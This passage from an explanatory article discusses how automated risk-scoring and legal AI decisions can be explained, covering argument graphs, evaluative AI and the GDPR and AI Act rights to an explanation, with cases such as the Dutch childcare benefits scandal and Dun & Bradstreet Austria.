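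Some of the most important objections are to the rules themselves. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) describe an opaque program that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The program was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities demanded money back from families who had done nothing wrong. A trace might have revealed that nationality raised a family's risk score, but the family would still have needed a way to demand a reason for that rule and get it removed. Prajescu and Confalonieri think argumentation is the best basis for explaining decisions in law, where rules have exceptions and people disagree about values, but they list tests in real courts among the work still to do.

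### Evidence without a recommendation

In another proposal, which Miller calls evaluative AI, a program presents several possibilities with the evidence for and against each, and the person decides. The program doesn't recommend one because people who see a recommendation first may follow it too readily or dismiss it without much thought.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests building such programs from argument graphs with numerical strengths. In its example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, ends at 0.31. The doctor sees this ranking and the symptoms that influenced it most, and can change a weight or add evidence.

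For the 60-year-old woman, a program of this kind might show hypertension, cholesterol and C-reactive protein as evidence for high risk, and HDL cholesterol as evidence against it, so nobody would have to defend the figure 52.8. However, a program that also ranks the possibilities needs starting scores and a semantics, so it still relies on conventions, though they are less visible. In the treatment example, any change in a weight that helped only the antiviral drugs would break the tie and rank them first. Yin and colleagues want rankings to be robust against small changes in the weights, but say it is unclear whether existing methods ensure this.

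They report no experiment, and describe practical work on evaluative AI as being at an early stage. The best evidence so far comes from a version without argument graphs. Le and colleagues used the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how strongly a piece of evidence e supports a hypothesis h:

weight = log [P(e given h) / P(e given not h)]

If high cholesterol occurred in 60% of patients who died and 40% of those who survived, its weight would be the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41. Unlike a value of 75 for high risk, this weight has a meaning that one can check against data. In experiments that Le and colleagues reported in 2024, people who saw such evidence made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation. They also relied on the program less, but were slightly more likely to fail to use its help when it would have been right. These results support showing evidence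 for and against, but don't establish whether an argument graph would improve on a simple list.

### What EU law requires

People in the European Union have some legal rights to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies and public bodies may make fully automated decisions with serious effects only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

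The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

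Giving the woman a centroid formula would not meet this standard, and neither would giving her the full graph of 14 arguments and eight attacks. A good explanation based on the argument-based system might be that her score is an average of nine findings, that hypertension and cholesterol raised it most, and that a cholesterol reading just below 6.19 would have reduced it from 52.8 to 46.9. An expert system could support almost the same explanation. Someone using Rizzo and Longo's fuzzy system with the mean of maxima would have to tell her that lower cholesterol would not have changed her score. She could understand that, but it might well prompt her to contest the score.

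The GDPR rights may not apply if a doctor makes the decision and treats the score as one piece of information among many. In a 2023 judgment about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. A hospital that always followed the score therefore could not avoid the rules just by having a doctor sign the form.

When people make a decision with the help of AI, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can give the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect that person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and no other uses, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The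 list would include an insurer's use of the woman's score to price life insurance, but not diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027, which was the Act's original date for high-risk AI in regulated products. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 depends on that classification, so where the delay applies, people may have to wait until it ends to use the right.

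It is also uncertain whether a clinician's rules would count as AI. The Act's introductory text includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge but excludes those that only carry out operations automatically under rules written entirely by people. An argument-based system could plausibly fit either description. The GDPR does not depend on whether a system counts as AI.

| Demand | Which explanations would meet it |
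|---|---|
| An intelligible account of the procedure actually used (GDPR) | A short, accurate summary from an expert system or from arguments with grounded semantics; a fuzzy weighted average with more explanation; a centroid only with difficulty |
| How different data would have changed the result (suggested by the Court) | Any of the methods, by recalculating the score |
| A real chance to contest the decision (GDPR) | Any method for incorrect data, and arguments most easily for disputed exceptions, but a person must review the objection |
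| The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act) | None alone, because the insurer or other user must explain how the score affected its decision |
| Why high risk is worth 75, or why the program takes a mean (neither law asks for this explicitly) | None from the rules alone; calibration can support the resulting risk estimate |
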